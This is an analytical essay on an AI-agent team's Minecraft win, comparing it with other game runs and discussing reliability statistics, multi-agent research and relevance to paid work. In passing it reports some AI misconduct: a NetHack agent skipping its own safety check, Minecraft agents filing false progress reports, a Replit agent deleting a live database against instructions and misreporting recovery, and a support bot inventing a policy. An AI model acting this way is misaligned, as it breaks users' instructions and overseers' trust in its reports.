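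The software that manages an agent's memory also affects its performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning and compacted long histories, it scored 99.9%, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000.

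An AI agent's success in a long game can depend heavily on the difficulty setting. In the card game Slay the Spire, leading models win more than 90% of games on the easiest setting and at most 20% on the hardest, according to *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026). A report that a model "beat Slay the Spire" could refer to a win on either setting.

The Argon agents had to find both a fortress and a stronghold for themselves, whereas a map chosen in advance can have either one close to the starting point.

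A team with more agents can finish sooner but do more total work. A single agent that took 60 hours to kill the dragon would be much slower than the Argon team, but it would use only 55% as many agent-hours.

The cost of a win should include failed attempts. If a developer reports a win that cost $100 but omits nine failed attempts that cost $100 each, the true cost is $1,000. Faldor and colleagues deserve credit for saying that their run was the first they launched.

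A seventh check, specific to games, is whether the game waits while the model generates its next move. Minecraft keeps running during that time. Pokémon and NetHack wait, and the Portal player used software that froze the game between moves.

### The two dragon kills from September

On September 15, 2026, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon on Normal difficulty as part of *Mine AI MCP*, a community project published under the name AI Bengineering. Faldor and colleagues cite the project in their paper and say the agent called 37 high-level Minecraft tools.

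A single call to a high-level tool can, for example, find a furnace, walk to it and smelt a stack of iron, which might otherwise take a page of code. The Argon agents had to write and debug code like that themselves. The Opus 5 agent therefore had an easier programming job, but its fights were harder because endermen and the dragon do much more damage on Normal. Finding out which difference matters more would require running one of the two models under the other's conditions.

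Opus 5 killed the dragon as a single agent with good tools, so a team isn't necessary. Faldor and colleagues present their result partly as evidence that agents can coordinate over a long task. Their agents did coordinate, but their win alone doesn't show that they succeeded because they coordinated.

Faldor and colleagues don't give the time, deaths, cost or number of attempts for the Opus 5 run. AI Bengineering has published its code and a dataset, which might allow someone to work out some of these figures. The number of deaths would be especially interesting. If one agent on Normal difficulty died 20 times, the Argon team's 605 deaths would look like a weakness of the agents or their setup, and not just what to expect when language models beat the game.

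The other dragon kill came from a project by the developer Malde, who created its public code repository on September 20. The project paired a planning model with a second model that selected actions, and it ran on a fixed speedrun map on Peaceful difficulty. Its name, *Astra and JEV Minecraft agent*, suggests that one of the two models was GPT-6 Astra. The run's time, deaths, cost and number of attempts are also unknown.

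Peaceful difficulty changes the task considerably because, with no blazes, the agent needed a portal that already had all twelve eyes. A random world almost never has one, so unless Malde changed the difficulty partway through, someone almost certainly chose a map that did.

If so, the agent could skip the fortress, the blazes and the ender pearls. The Argon agents took about nine hours, a third of their run, to get from a lit Nether portal to their first eyes of ender. Peaceful difficulty also removes most of the monsters that kept killing the Argon agents. Malde's agent killed the dragon, but in a much shorter and safer game.

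### Was the Argon run the first?

Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their result is the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". They say the agents used only the standard Mineflayer library, without maps scouted in advance or other game-specific tools written by people.

These additions could describe how the agents won or qualify the word "first". The claim holds up only if they qualify it, because the paper cites the two September projects as end-to-end dragon kills and mentions no human help during them. So Miranda was wrong to write in a headline that Gemini 4 had achieved the impossible.

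Each condition excludes a different rival:

- **No scouted map** excludes Malde's run. It does not exclude the Opus 5 run as far as anyone can tell, because the paper doesn't say what kind of map that agent played.
- **No other game-specific tools written by people** excludes the Opus 5 run.
- **"By AI agents"** excludes conventional bots, whose developers write the strategy in advance. AltoClef, an open-source bot of this kind, beat Minecraft without human help in May 2021, according to its developers.

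The condition about tools is the weakest of the three. People also wrote Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin, and both are specific to Minecraft. The plugin is fairly high-level, since it can handle a whole journey from a single command. The Argon agents had some help of this kind, though less than the Opus 5 agent. Faldor and colleagues don't say who wrote the 37 tools. If Claude wrote some of them, as is common for new software in 2026, "written by humans" would exclude fewer tools than it appears to.

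A safer claim is that this is the first known case of general-purpose agents beating Minecraft in a random world with only standard Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin, writing all the other game code themselves. That is still a real achievement, but it is a considerably narrower claim than "AI beats Minecraft for the first time".

### Minecraft agents before and since

In 2022, the MineDojo project listed killing the Ender Dragon, starting with nothing in a new world, as one of its most ambitious goals. In 2023, Voyager used a language model to write Mineflayer programs and saved the working ones in a library of skills. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds by trial and error, without human examples, and Dreamer 4 later collected them after training only on recorded play. Faldor and colleagues say that in long runs, earlier language-model agents mostly got no further than diamond tools,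 which their own agents could make within about two hours.

News coverage since October doesn't seem to include another dragon kill. This is weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because both of the September projects appeared as code repositories, and reporters could easily miss a similar one.

Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* covers a 141-hour Minecraft test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in the test, but it spent several hours growing potatoes after a creeper blew it up.

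Astra, a leading model, got stuck even though its test lasted more than five times as long as Argon's 27-hour run, so a shortage of time can't have been the only problem. Astra may have played alone, on a harder setting or with fewer tools, and any of these could explain the result. Without those details, the test doesn't show that Argon is better at Minecraft than Astra.

### Pokémon and Portal

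Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue twice in 2025, first in just over 800 hours and then in about 406. Pokémon Blue and Minecraft have almost nothing in common except their length, so the 27-hour Minecraft run doesn't show that Google's agents became 15 times faster after the second Pokémon run.

The two Pokémon runs are more useful to compare with each other than with the Minecraft run. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the software that connected Gemini to the game. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, he kept changing this software during the first run and left it fixed for the second. Better software is therefore probably a large part of why the second run took half as long. The first run's time also includes developing the setup, whereas the Minecraft run's 27 hours began only after the researchers had finished theirs.

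Zhang's software gave Gemini information from the game's memory, kept a map of the places it had visited, and let it use helper agents to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. That was considerably more game-specific help than the Argon agents had.

Failure sets a player back even less in Pokémon than in Minecraft. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player returns to the last place they healed and loses half their money, but keeps their Pokémon, progress and items, whereas janesick's twelve blaze powder burned with it in Minecraft. A Pokémon agent can lose the same battle 50 times, grow a little stronger each time, and win the next one.

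The Portal run is closer to the Minecraft run in time and cost. Notebookcheck reports that an AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the full 3D game without a walkthrough. The model finished in about 24 hours, after about 3,300 tool calls, for less than $600.

That is at most 18 cents per tool call, compared with 19 cents for each of the Argon agents' programs at the introductory price (both calculated from the totals). The figures are close partly by chance, since the models have different prices and a Minecraft program usually does more than a button press. Still, both runs took about a day and about 3,000 actions and cost between $500 and $600, although the games are quite different.

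The pauses make the Portal run easier in one important respect. Astra could take any amount of time over a jump, while the Argon agents' characters usually stood waiting between programs as the game continued around them. They would probably have died far less often if Minecraft had also paused during those gaps.

### NetHack, where a death ends the game

When Google DeepMind announced the Minecraft result, researchers brought up the game NetHack. To win, the player explores a randomly generated dungeon drawn in text characters, finds the Amulet of Yendor at the bottom, carries it back up and offers it to their god. Players call this an ascension. If the character dies, the player loses everything they had collected and starts again with a new character in a new dungeon.

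*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human players take years to master NetHack without guides, and that it's difficult to tell which of an agent's earlier actions led to its success or failure. The Argon agents had a similar problem with the healing crystals, but they could keep fighting the same dragon until they worked it out.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) gives an example of how easily an agent can lose a game. Praying in NetHack heals a character who is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently, but it can be fatal at other times. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 had a program that refused risky prayers. Early in the experiment, the agent dug down to the eleventh level with a beginner's character, fell to 3 of its 18 health points, and prayed by sending keystrokes directly to the game, which skipped the check. It died with a score of 576.

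The agent then added a rule to pray only through the program. Later in the experiment, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, recovered fully from 8 of 94 health points, and reached a score of 25,822. Later agents still sometimes skipped the check and died.

After their own mistakes, the Argon agents made similar rules, such as never waiting on the arrival platform in the End. In Minecraft, the character that made the mistake can come back and use the rule in the same world, while in NetHack the rule can help only the next character.

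Researchers probably had GPT-6 Astra's result in mind. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) reports that Astra won the game on September 21 after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. As far as Kenny could determine, no agent based on a language model had won before. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, widely considered one of the easiest characters to win with, and was allowed to use the game's source code.

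In January, Kenny believed an agent would need carefully handmade software to win, but Astra built all of that software itself. In this respect, the NetHack run is closer to the Argon run than the Opus 5 dragon kill is, because the agents in both the NetHack and Argon runs wrote their own tools.

This "first" also needs a qualifier, because a conventional program called BotHack won NetHack in 2014, according to *Will an artificial agent ascend in NetHack* on the prediction market Manifold. BotHack collected everything it needed with a trick called pudding farming, which later versions of the game don't allow. Manifold traders at one point gave a 12% chance that any artificial agent would win a newer version by the end of 2024.

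More wins followed in November at Antithesis, a software-testing company, according to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026). Antithesis makes a system that can return a program to an earlier state and try something else from there, so anyone comparing these wins with Astra's would first have to check whether a death really ended the game.

### Is the Minecraft result less impressive?

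Joseph Suarez, a researcher who develops reinforcement learning software, considers the Minecraft result far less impressive. The comparison with NetHack strongly supports this view.

Astra won NetHack in 37,140 turns with a single character, whose death would have ended the game. In Minecraft, each Argon agent died every 11 minutes on average, and the agents would have had almost no chance of winning if they had played the same way with one life each. There were also four of them, playing on the lowest practical difficulty setting, and they could find ore through solid rock. Human experience also suggests that NetHack is harder, since the median player finishes Minecraft in 45 hours, while NetHack takes years to master.

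There are some good replies, though.

Astra could consider a dangerous turn for as long as it needed because NetHack pauses between moves. Minecraft keeps running while an agent thinks, so a zombie could kill the Argon agents' characters while the agents were still planning. Some of the 605 deaths therefore came from slowness rather than bad judgment, although Faldor and colleagues' figures don't show how many.

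Astra also had retries. It lost two games before it won, and it could improve its software between attempts. Starting a new game from nothing is much less forgiving than respawning in Minecraft, but Astra's 37,140 turns without a death are still the best of three results. The Argon team won on its first launch.

Games that are harder for people may not always be harder for AI. Astra won NetHack but got stuck growing potatoes in the 141-hour Minecraft test. The conditions were different, so this doesn't prove that Minecraft is harder for Astra, but it is a reason not to treat Minecraft as easy.

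Killing the dragon doesn't require teamwork, since the Opus 5 agent did it alone. The researchers chose to test coordination, so pointing out that the Argon agents had to work as a team is a weaker reply.

On balance, Suarez is right if the question is how well agents avoid fatal mistakes, because Astra's ascension is much better evidence of that than a run with 605 deaths. The Minecraft run is better evidence that agents can keep working toward a goal after repeated failures, in a game that keeps running while they decide what to do. For a more direct comparison, researchers could have the same model play both games, either by running Argon on NetHack with Kenny's rules or by putting four Astra agents into a random Minecraft world on Easy with standard Mineflayer and the pathfinding plugin.

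## What one success says about reliability

The run showed that four Argon agents can beat Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run and say that it cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds.

### One win in one attempt

One win in one run gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the agents' success rate in new worlds. The interval excludes any success rate that would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time. The chance of winning a single run equals the success rate, so only rates below 2.5% are excluded. The upper end is 100% because agents that never fail would also have won.

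So the success rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. The team might win every run or only one in 30.

The win is some evidence that the agents are reliable, since it was nine times as likely if their true success rate is 90% as it was if the rate is 10%. Someone who had thought every success rate equally likely beforehand should now give the agents a two-in-three chance of winning a second run. But that figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, and would be much lower for someone who had expected most long runs to get stuck.

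The 2,783 programs and 605 deaths show in detail how the agents play, but they all come from one team in one world, so the sample still contains only one win or loss.

The success rate also depends on how long the agents get, so a rate for a task like this means little without a time limit. With unlimited time they might win almost every run, but with a 24-hour limit they would have failed even this one, which took 27 hours.

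In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of test, in which researchers study one long task closely instead of scoring hundreds of short ones. They think such tests are good for showing what an agent can do under favorable conditions, which gives early warning of abilities that may soon be common. But they warn that when the chance of success is low, one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Two runs of the same agent can even differ more than runs of different agents.

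### What "first launch" rules out

A developer who runs an agent 20 times and publishes the best run can make a poor agent look good. If the agent wins 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of winning at least once in 20 attempts. Faldor and colleagues say the successful run was their first launch, which rules out that kind of selection.

Success on the first launch doesn't rule out earlier development. The coding agent existed before the run, and people had presumably improved it on many other tasks. The researchers may also have tested the connection to Minecraft or tried shorter goals before the launch they count as the first. That would have been reasonable, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs before a test like this. But the first launch may not go as well for someone who builds a similar setup from scratch.

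One success also doesn't rule out failures at other companies and universities, because researchers are less likely to write a paper about a failed run. Suppose ten teams each launched one run with a 10% chance of winning. There is a 65% chance that at least one team would win, and most people would hear only about the winning runs. Nobody knows how many other teams tried. Researchers could avoid this problem by announcing a run before they start it and reporting the result either way.

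### Winning once and winning every time

Researchers use three measures of success with confusingly similar names:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If each attempt has the same independent chance p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that wins 80% of its runs is almost certain to win at least one of five, but has only a 33% chance of winning all five.

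In practice, researchers have to estimate these numbers from a limited set of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual formula for pass^k on a task where an agent succeeds in c of m runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m, so the formula gives the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If the Minecraft team won eight runs out of ten, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three would contain only wins, so the estimate of pass^3 would be 47%.

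Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent setups ten times each on 500 programming tasks. One setup, which used a model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, those last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5% (calculated from the formulas above). The real figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The Minecraft team might similarly win dependably when a fortress is close to the portal and rarely when it isn't, but we can't tell from a single world.

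Bjarnason and colleagues also found that repeated attempts at a task usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text. Scores varied even with the randomness setting at zero, which in theory should make a model's output repeatable. Their agents worked alone and never compacted their histories. Results would probably vary more with four agents that compact their histories and act in a random world that keeps moving while they think.

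An agent's score on a single task can vary greatly between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Its best run alone would have put it level with Claude Opus.

### Humanity's First Exam

Even on easy questions, the best models are noticeably less dependable than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants.

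The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get every variant in a family right on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

Each family has four variants, and each variant is tried four times, so a model must give 16 correct answers to pass a family. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would pass only 61% of families. The models did better because their mistakes clustered in particular families. Clustered mistakes are easier to tolerate, as long as users know which questions cause them.

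Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had already got wrong, so the scores don't represent performance on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the Minecraft agents didn't need visual perception. The test also doesn't include tools or long tasks. The results are still a useful warning about the Minecraft run, because an agent that makes thousands of model calls depends on the model repeatedly getting easy things right.

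### The other parts of reliability

How often an agent succeeds is only part of how reliable it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and split them into twelve measures. The last column applies their ideas to Minecraft:

| Dimension | What they measured | What to measure in Minecraft |
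| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task had the same result, similar actions and similar costs | Wins, hours and tokens over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Wins with more server crashes or a reworded objective |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results | Forecasts of whether the team will win before the deadline |
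| Safety | How often an agent broke rules, and how much harm this did | Use of server commands or exploits |

One run provides a little evidence about robustness, because the team carried on after six server restarts. It also provides some evidence about safety, because neither the Observer nor the researchers found any cheating. It provides no evidence about consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then averaging over the tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

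Predictability also has two parts, calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but its unchanging confidence doesn't help identify the 20% of cases where it failed. In the Minecraft run, auratian retracted its own false report, but a teammate had to point out janesick's. Two examples don't show how often the agents detect their own failures.

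To help measure this, researchers could ask the Observer every few hours for the probability that the team will win before the deadline, without disturbing the players. Such forecasts are often graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result. For a 90% forecast, the squared difference is 0.01 if the team wins and 0.81 if it loses, so confident mistakes worsen the score a lot.

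Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and customer service tasks. They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though capability rose quickly. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse after a harmless change in wording.

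Calibration had improved in recent models, but their ability to tell successes from failures had not clearly improved on the web research tasks and was worse in some of the newest models. Gemini 4 Argon was not in the study and may be more reliable, but a day-long win doesn't show that it is, because capability had improved much faster than reliability in the models studied.

### Thirty more runs

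The next step is to run the same setup again in new worlds, but evaluators often can't afford repeated runs. *Transect* (2026) lists the lack of them among the main problems with long agent tests, and Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler for about $20,000. A Minecraft run is much cheaper. At the standard price, 30 runs like this one would use about $31,200 in tokens.

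Thirty wins would put the success rate above 90% with 95% confidence, because a team that wins 90% of its runs has only a 4% chance of winning 30 in a row. With some losses, the range would be wider. These are two-sided 95% intervals, which allow for error in both directions, so 30 wins give a lower end of 88% here:

| Wins out of 30 | Range for the true success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 88% to 100% |
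| 29 | 83% to 99.9% |
| 27 | 73% to 98% |
| 24 | 61% to 92% |
| 15 | 31% to 69% |

A team with a true success rate of 95% would have only a 21% chance of winning 30 times in a row, so one or two losses wouldn't mean the agents are unreliable.

The researchers should settle a few things before the first run:

1. **A time limit.** Forty-eight hours would give a team nearly twice as long as the original run took. At the same rate of spending, a run that failed at the limit would cost about $1,830, so even 30 failures would cost about $55,000.
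2. **A new random world for each run.** Thirty runs in one world would show how often the agents beat that world. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, makes a similar recommendation, because an agent that spends its time on a large shelter in one run may get less done elsewhere.
3. **A rule for server failures.** If the researchers decide afterwards which crashes excuse a loss, they can easily make the agents look better than they are.
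4. **A promise to report every run.** This should include any that the researchers stop early.

Including supervision by the Observer, which probably cost about half as much as the players, 30 winning runs would cost about $48,000. They would take 34 days if run one after another, but researchers with enough machines could run them all at once and finish within two days.

They could also start with ten runs for $10,400. Five losses would be enough to show that the setup isn't dependable. Ten wins would only show that the success rate is above 69%, which would be a reason to pay for the other 20 runs.

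### Changing one thing at a time

Repeating the run would show how often the agents win. To find out why they win, researchers would also have to change one condition at a time and keep everything else the same. The obvious changes to test are Normal difficulty, one agent instead of four, no shared memory, no ability to see through rock, and another model.

Running the original setup and each of the five changes 30 times would cost about $187,000 at this run's price. Even then, researchers could detect only large effects on the win rate. By a standard sample-size calculation, they need about 32 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 60%, and about 200 for a fall from 90% to 80%. Those 200 runs would cost roughly $208,000 per condition.

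Comparing times would take fewer runs than comparing win rates. If two versions of the team both win nine times out of ten, but one usually reaches the End in 14 hours and the other in 30, ten runs of each could well be enough to show the difference. Using the same ten worlds for every version would also help, since an unlucky map would slow all of them. Ten runs each of the original and the five changed versions would cost about $62,000.

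### Is a team better than one agent?

A team of agents is often no better than a single agent when both get the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using matched computing budgets. One of its six benchmarks, PlanCraft, tests planning in a Minecraft environment. Single agents completed 57% of PlanCraft tasks on average. Teams whose members could all talk to each other completed 33%, and the worst kind of team completed 17%.

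The PlanCraft tasks had little work for agents to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite and crafted the wall. A team with a manager assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, though only the crafting was necessary. On financial analysis, where agents could read different sources at the same time, the same kind of team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%.

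Beating the dragon involves both parallel and sequential work, since the agents could gather supplies at the same time but then had to wait for blaze powder. PlanCraft tasks also take only a few steps, while the Minecraft run took thousands, so PlanCraft results are weak evidence about a 27-hour game even though the two look alike.

Most other recent comparisons are also discouraging for teams:

- *CooperBench* (2026) found that two coding agents did worse than one agent with the same work. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.
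- In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and a single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance.
- *COOP²* (2026) tested teams in Crafter, a simpler survival game. Three GPT-5.4 agents scored 809 when they planned separately and 267 when they had to communicate through a central agent. A weaker model gained from the same arrangement.

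The Minecraft team avoided some of these problems. It sent only 229 messages, or about one every seven minutes, so its agents can't have spent much time talking. In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026), by contrast, messages and model calls increased rapidly as teams grew. Much of the Minecraft team's cooperation also consisted of handing things over, such as leaving pearls in a chest. According to *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents find handovers easier than actions they must perform at exactly the same moment.

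There is also a theoretical argument against teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) points out that a message between agents can't contain more information about the right answer than the full context it came from. An agent with the full context should therefore do at least as well as a team that passes messages. This argument applies to a question that one agent can read in full, but it is much less conclusive in Minecraft, where one character can't watch a fortress and a forest at the same time. A team of four may benefit more from having four characters in the world than from having four agents to reason.

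### A fair test of teamwork

If four agents beat one in 27 hours, it could be because they had four times as many agent-hours. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of agent teams and found this problem throughout. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one model, 53 showed no advantage for the team once the model could make several attempts and combine the answers.

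Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for such comparisons. Researchers can credit teamwork with a gain only if the team beat an alternative that used at least as many resources. They can rule out a gain only if an alternative did at least as well with no more resources. They should choose which resources to match before seeing the results.

For Minecraft, this suggests two comparisons with the team:

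- **One agent with 109 hours.** It would get the same number of agent-hours as the team and cost roughly the same. If it won less often, the team's advantage would not be due to extra computing.
- **Four agents in four separate worlds, for 27 hours each.** This would count as a success if any of them killed the dragon. An agent that wins 40% of the time on its own would give the group an 87% chance, without any cooperation.

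The team could lose the comparison with the 109-hour agent and still be worth using, because it would deliver the result sooner.

### Which changes to test first

1. **One agent.** This is the most uncertain of the five. Research on teams gives good reasons to expect either result, and Claude Opus 5 has already killed the dragon alone, though with more help from its tools. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If one Argon agent wins most of its runs, the other three may add little except speed.
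2. **Normal difficulty.** The agents might need only a few more hours, or they might never finish. Either result would be easier to compare with the Opus 5 run.
3. **Another model.** This would show how much of the result is due to Argon and how much to the coding agent and the game. The cost would depend on the other model's prices.
4. **No shared memory.** This is worth testing only if the team clearly beats one agent, since otherwise there is no advantage for the shared notes to explain. The agents should keep the chat, so that only one thing changes.
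5. **No view through rock.** Researchers could hide every block that doesn't touch air. The agents would probably need longer to find diamonds, but they had iron tools within 14 minutes and spent half of the run in the End, where there is no ore to find. Of the five changes, this one seems the least likely to turn a win into a loss.

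## Whether the result carries over to paid work

Faldor and colleagues argue that the run is relevant to paid work because complex software and enterprise tasks require the same long-horizon coding and coordination between agents. They add that agents need skills such as recovering from failure and pursuing a goal for more than a day to work reliably alongside people.

This is plausible. The players were instances of a general-purpose coding agent, using the tools it has for software work, so whatever kept them going for 27 hours would presumably help on a long software project too. But a job can require more than the ability to keep going. A delivery driver has to stay awake for a whole shift, and an employer would also want to know how often the driver crashes.

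### Where mistakes are as cheap as in the game

The conditions that let the agents afford hundreds of failures hold much better for some jobs than for others:

| In the game | Fixing a bug, with tests and version control | Paying a company's suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can try again | Yes | Yes, but a second attempt may pay the supplier twice |
| Finished work survives a failure | Yes | Yes |
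| Errors show up quickly | Usually, if the tests cover them | Often only when somebody checks the accounts |
| There is no deadline | Sometimes | No |
| A saved copy can undo damage | Yes, until the release | No, restoring the records doesn't bring back the money |

Version control lets a developer return to any saved version of a program's code. An agent can therefore break its own copy 50 times, and the company loses little except the price of the tokens. If a released version corrupts customers' files, however, going back to the old version prevents further damage but doesn't repair the files.

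Mistakes matter much more when an agent makes payments. Suppose an agent's program sends $10,000 to a supplier, then times out before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and runs the program again, which is usually sensible in Minecraft, but here it sends the supplier another $10,000. Developers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and rejecting duplicates, but they have to build that in beforehand, and it won't stop an agent from paying a fraudulent invoice once.

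The harm from an agent's mistake depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, even though he had told it not to change anything. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier state, much as the Minecraft server returned to its latest save after a crash.

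In the other incident, in April, an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, told customers about a nonexistent new policy that limited each subscription to one device. Before the company corrected the mistake, some customers said they were canceling. Cursor could apologize and offer a refund, but it couldn't undo the message the way a Minecraft world can be restored from an earlier save.

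### How much the agents' persistence is worth

The Minecraft agents kept pursuing their goal for hours and through repeated errors. That persistence is useful in almost any long job, because an agent that forgets its goal after three hours or gives up at the twentieth error can't finish a week-long project, however careful it is.

Mistakes also do almost no harm in some work outside games. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours, slightly longer than the Minecraft run, to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. When a step fails the check, nothing is damaged and the agent can try another.

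Teams of agents have done useful engineering under similar conditions. In an August post, Google (2026) described teams running on Gemini 3.7 Flash that built a processor simulator and got performance improvements into the official versions of two open-source libraries. The teams could compare the simulator with real hardware and measure whether the libraries ran faster.

The Minecraft run tested persistence only where mistakes had almost no consequences. The agents had little reason to be careful, and the run didn't show whether they could be. An employer would want an agent to keep trying things until one works when it is fixing a bug, but almost never when it has access to the company's bank account.

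The run is therefore decent evidence about software development before release, but very weak evidence about work that consists mainly of irreversible actions. Researchers could learn more by limiting the same team to, say, 50 deaths and seeing whether it plays differently.

Many jobs combine the two kinds of work. An agent answering a customer's complaint can look up the order, draft a reply and rewrite it ten times without harming anyone, but sending the reply is risky. A company can have a person approve each message first, which lets the agent keep retrying safely, but the company then has to pay that person.

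### Agents on real freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how well AI agents do paid work from start to finish. According to The Decoder, its 240 freelance projects are worth a combined $144,000, an average of $600 each, and cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis.

Each agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to produce finished work. Human evaluators then compare that work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The agent passes if its work is at least as good, judged by what a paying client would accept. The index's automation rate is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit for work that is nearly right.

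In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The rates in between come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last column is calculated:

| Agent's model | Automation rate | Projects passed out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
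| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

(Some news reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects.)

This very fast rise is much better evidence about paid work than a dragon kill is. Some of the rise comes from better tools and larger budgets. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

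Under that arrangement, as in Minecraft, an agent can make as many bad drafts as its budget allows. The evaluators see only the final version, but they judge it only once. The index doesn't measure damage, however. An agent that delivers an unusable ring design fails the project, but no jeweler wastes gold on it. An employer can therefore learn from the 41.3% rate how often the work is good enough, but not how much harm the other 58.7% would do.

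The index also gives reason to doubt that endurance is the main thing agents lack. The Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success rates were no lower on projects that had taken the professionals longer. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, where being able to work for 27 hours wouldn't help much.

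### Week-long tasks and matters of judgment

On November 20, METR updated its time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

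A working week is longer than most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元. If the same horizon applied to those projects, Astra should pass well over half of them, but it passed about 21% in Anthropic's comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has based its horizons on software tasks. Software is unusually easy for an agent to check as it works.

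The latest update also included work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

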